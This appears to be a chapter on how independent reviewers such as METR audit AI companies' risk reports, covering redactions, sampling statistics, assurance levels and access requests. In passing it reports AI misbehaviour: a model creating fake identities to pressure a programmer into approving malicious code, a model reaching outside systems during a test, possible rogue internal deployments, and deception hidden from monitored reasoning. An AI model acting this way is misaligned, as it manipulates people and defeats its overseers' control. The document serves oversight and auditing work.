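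METR also received a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which acts much like an internal auditor. Anthropic (2025) showed this team all the text it planned to redact and asked both the team and METR whether the redactions were appropriate. Internal reviewers can easily ask colleagues questions, but the company whose report they criticise pays their salaries. Reading their critique early saves an outside reviewer time, though it may lead both groups to examine the same issues.

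METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted to rely on, and asked the company to confirm and briefly explain each one. One assumption was that Anthropic hadn't penalised the model in training for writing about deception or cheating in its reasoning. Google's small training run later showed that such a penalty can stop a model from admitting to this conduct in its reasoning without stopping the conduct itself.

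Anthropic first answered on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that anyone lied. Whoever filled in the checklist apparently believed the answer, and nobody had looked closely enough before METR asked. A completed checklist therefore shows what a company believes about its records, which may differ from what the records contain.

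METR tried to check the other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, its internal messaging system, and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR managed only one interview before publishing, and it revealed no substantial inconsistency. Even if METR had picked this employee at random, the formula for samples of decision records would give a very weak result:

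> (1 − p)¹ = 0.05, so p = 95%

If one randomly chosen employee's account matches the checklist, reviewers can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 95% of the staff would have contradicted it. They can't draw even this conclusion if the employee volunteered for the interview.

Some answers remained unchecked. METR couldn't directly verify, for example, Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown, although these estimates helped rule out a large jump in ability. The public report's redactions, which covered the estimates, were small, and METR thought them reasonable. At METR's suggestion, the report disclosed that METR had seen the hidden estimates.

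An earlier version of METR's review contained six significant objections and 17 minor ones. The published version has three significant objections and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The fixes improved the report, but they make the published review a poor guide to how well Anthropic assesses risk without help.

### Evidence from after the release

METR dealt with this problem in its next review. Anthropic gave it an unredacted report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February 2026, and a revised version on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has a version for each, and METR recommends the first because it covers the report as originally received. Nygard's rule of keeping superseded decision records likewise lets readers see what the company believed before anyone corrected it.

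Anthropic again redacted text that it thought could help people misuse its models or that was commercially sensitive. METR's main objection was to the tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

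In May, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had based its conclusion partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and METR's own research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

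METR also found that Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a "no", an error it could find only because it had seen more than the summary. If a company asked 20 people whether the model could replace a researcher and all of them said no, the 95% upper bound on the share of staff who think it could would be 14%. If one person didn't answer, the bound would be 15% based on the other 19, or 22% if that person would have said yes. If 200 people were asked and all said no, the bound would be 1.5%, so the size of the survey matters more than the error.

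METR agreed with Anthropic because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

In both reviews METR therefore relied partly on what had happened since the release. That was reasonable, but it means METR's agreement doesn't show that Anthropic's records were good enough. This kind of evidence is also unavailable for a model that only the developer's employees have used.

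### Deeper access and more redactions

In October 2026 METR was reviewing the August risk report with two levels of access. One team, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), worked only from the internal version of the report for its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that another METR team now had "employee-like access".

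METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes work equivalent to two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data, which ranges from training measurements to forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The assessment therefore tested how much a reviewer can learn from records and interviews alone.

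METR used a routine entry in Anthropic's records, the date each model became available to most employees, to put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Including the newer unreleased models gave more reason than the public releases alone to think that progress had sped up permanently rather than jumped once.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On a combined benchmark score, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates under other assumptions ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence, which seems right because an engineer who writes code 12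 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

METR could also compare the public August report with the private one. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

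The public sentence was compatible with 1.97, but the data are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Readers of the public report couldn't have known how close the decision was. Comparing the public and private versions of a document takes little effort, and here it revealed a sentence that was true but misleading.

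METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the hidden items. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

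METR thus had much better access than in 2025, but outsiders could check much less of the reasoning. Outsiders have to trust METR, so its independence matters more. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

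Halfway through METR's review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on this. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, so this is only weak evidence of a problem, but readers who didn't know the check was dropped might assume that METR had done it.

### Questionnaires and access to the models

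Early in 2026 METR ran a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

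Direct access lets a reviewer test some of a company's answers. In a later assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten working days with the model and ran a few evaluations of its own. If a fifth of the 212 scores were wrong, rerunning ten chosen at random would catch at least one about 90% of the time. But reruns can't test an answer about how many employees read the monitoring alerts, because that depends on the company, not the model.

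Companies could not veto the report on the four developers, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But METR let any participant withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR noted redactions explicitly only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR was unusually open about these compromises, but because of them, a lack of criticism of a particular company is weak evidence that METR found nothing to criticise.

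Reviewers can learn more by trying to defeat a safeguard than by asking about it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this, so for now OpenAI's statement is no stronger as evidence than a "Fixed" entry in a changelog.

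### A review by Claude

According to The Next Web, Anthropic also had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of its August 2026 risk report, with access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. Claude could search far more of this material than a person could. Its task was to compare the draft with these records and report anything false, missing or needlessly redacted.

Claude finished in 24 minutes. It called the section under review candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms, which Anthropic published. One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also fully redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative.

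Because the review is so fast, a company could run one on every draft, or ask 20 narrow questions instead of one broad one. But a fast review may not be thorough, so an outside reviewer should ask for a log of Claude's searches and the files it opened. Anthropic could also measure what Claude misses by removing mentions of ten known problems from a draft and counting how many Claude finds. Without such a test, "largely faithful" could mean that there was little to find or that Claude had looked in the wrong channels.

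Claude's access was also unusual because it included the code. In principle, it could have found a setting like the one that switched off the biology filters for contractors, even though the filters had logged nothing. It would have missed anything that staff discussed only on a call.

Claude began its review by disclosing its conflict of interest as "a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". The disclosure didn't remove the conflict, because Anthropic had trained the reviewer, written the question, chosen what it could read and controlled whether the answer became public. The past behavior of the reviewer, Mythos 5, is another reason for caution. Bot Mutiny reports that it had created fake identities during a British government test to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code.

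Claude's criticisms are more credible than its praise. A reviewer biased towards Anthropic would have had little reason to invent them, and people can check each one against the messages and files it came from. The praise carries less weight by Bloomfield and Rushby's test, because a biased reviewer would probably have written it too. An outside reviewer could ask to run another developer's model on the same records. That would remove part of the conflict of interest, although models from different companies can miss the same things.

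### Error, deception and AI Assurance Levels

Most of the checks so far look for mistakes, but a company might also deceive its reviewers, and catching that requires different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit takes on trust. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. They can rule out deception serious enough to affect the result only at the highest level.

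Applied to the records of the coding agent's maker, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 | Use of the coding agent's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company provides | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline | The maker picks out ADR 22, the changelog and the test count; the auditor checks them against each other |
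| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says | A near-term goal for the leading developers | The auditor draws records from the full list and compares them with the code and logs |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again | Not yet feasible | The auditor also checks that the list and logs are complete, using sources the team doesn't control |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could hide serious deception | Not yet feasible | The auditor relies on a record only if the maker couldn't have falsified it undetected |

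If 20 of the maker's 400 decision records were wrong by accident, a random sample of 59 would probably include at least one of them. But if the maker deceived the auditor by deleting those 20 before handing over the list, every sample from it would be clean, whatever its size. The auditor would need an independent count, such as the repository host's log of every file the team had uploaded.

Brundage and colleagues say the choice of level depends on the audit's purpose. For the coding agent, checking for error would probably be enough if a false record could waste a few hours of a customer's work. Ruling out deception matters much more when the company stands to gain a great deal from a false record, could easily produce one, and might cause irreversible harm. A developer deciding whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon may meet all three conditions. Auditors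 can't yet rule out deception, so they should say plainly that their conclusion assumes the company was honest.

METR's November assessment seems to go beyond AAL-1, since it covered non-public research across Anthropic and compared the company's public statements with its private ones. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, so METR couldn't rule out deception. Some of the proposal's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that do such assessments, and would gain work if developers adopted it. They also want safeguards that would bind their own organisations, including cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

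An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues note that a change to a model or its software can make a conclusion misleading within days, and want each finding to expire automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds. A finding about the approval gate in release 4.3 could expire as soon as the maker added a new way to delete data. This would work only if a program detected such additions, because engineers may not notice them, as happened in release 4.2.

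### Claims that a reviewer can check

Even a reviewer with full access to a company's records needs a definite claim to check against them. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. If a company says only that a risk is "low", a reviewer can read every message in its Slack channels and still not know what would prove the claim wrong.

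OpenAI's adoption of safety cases in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, may help. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI rewrote its safety rules in August because an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of that kind while it strengthened its safeguards.

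A safety case might claim that a model can't reach the internet during training. A reviewer could ask for the network settings, the logs of blocked connections and every exception staff had approved, and try to connect from inside the training environment. These checks make the claim easier to refute, but OpenAI would still choose the claims, so the reviewer should also look for important risks that no claim covers. Cotra's objection also applies to the evidence. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a very capable model would try to undermine human control, so a well-organised argument could rest on a test that measures the wrong thing.

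### What to ask for

Most outside reviewers have no legal power to demand records, so they need to agree on access before they start. For the coding agent, a reviewer could ask its maker for:

> Complete lists of decision records, pull requests, test runs and incidents since release 4.1, including abandoned and failed ones
>
> The raw logs behind every summary, with any periods when logging was off
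>
> The right to draw samples from all of these and to rerun tests
>
> Private interviews with the people who wrote the records, chosen by the reviewer

Complete lists of records matter because even an honest developer may choose its clearest records, which are probably about the decisions it understands best. In 2025 METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting incidents, documenting them and sharing them with reviewers, so that claims of finding nothing concerning would be more convincing. An empty list of incidents is poor evidence that none occurred if the company doesn't look for them. A reviewer could ask how staff report incidents, how many reports they made last year, and who decided which ones to drop.

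Raw logs let the reviewer find errors that don't show up in a summary, such as a missing answer counted as a "no". The logs may contain customers' data or trade secrets, so the developer could let the reviewer read them only on its premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest restricting the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, or having an AI model summarise it. A summary by the developer's own model would bring back the conflict of interest in Claude's review, so the reviewer should be able to check a sample of summaries against the originals.

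A reviewer's right to sample records is of little use if the developer can withhold some of them without disclosing it. The reviewer should count each withheld record as unresolved and not draw another in its place. If the developer withheld three of 59 sampled records and the other 56 were correct, the reviewer couldn't claim that fewer than 5% of all the records were wrong, because those three might be wrong. The agreement should also let the reviewer publish the number of refusals and redactions and say whether they affected the conclusions, even if the withheld material stays secret.

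For interviews, the reviewer should choose people from the lists of authors and speak to them before they see the company's answers. Suppose 40 engineers have worked on the approval gate and four know that it misses some deletions. Interviewing one engineer at random gives a 10% chance of reaching one of the four, while interviewing 15 gives an 86% chance of reaching at least one. An engineer who knows about the problem still has to mention it, and is more likely to if the question is specific. It is easy to answer yes to "Is the gate reliable?", so the reviewer could instead ask whoever wrote ADR 22 what the team would have built with six more weeks.
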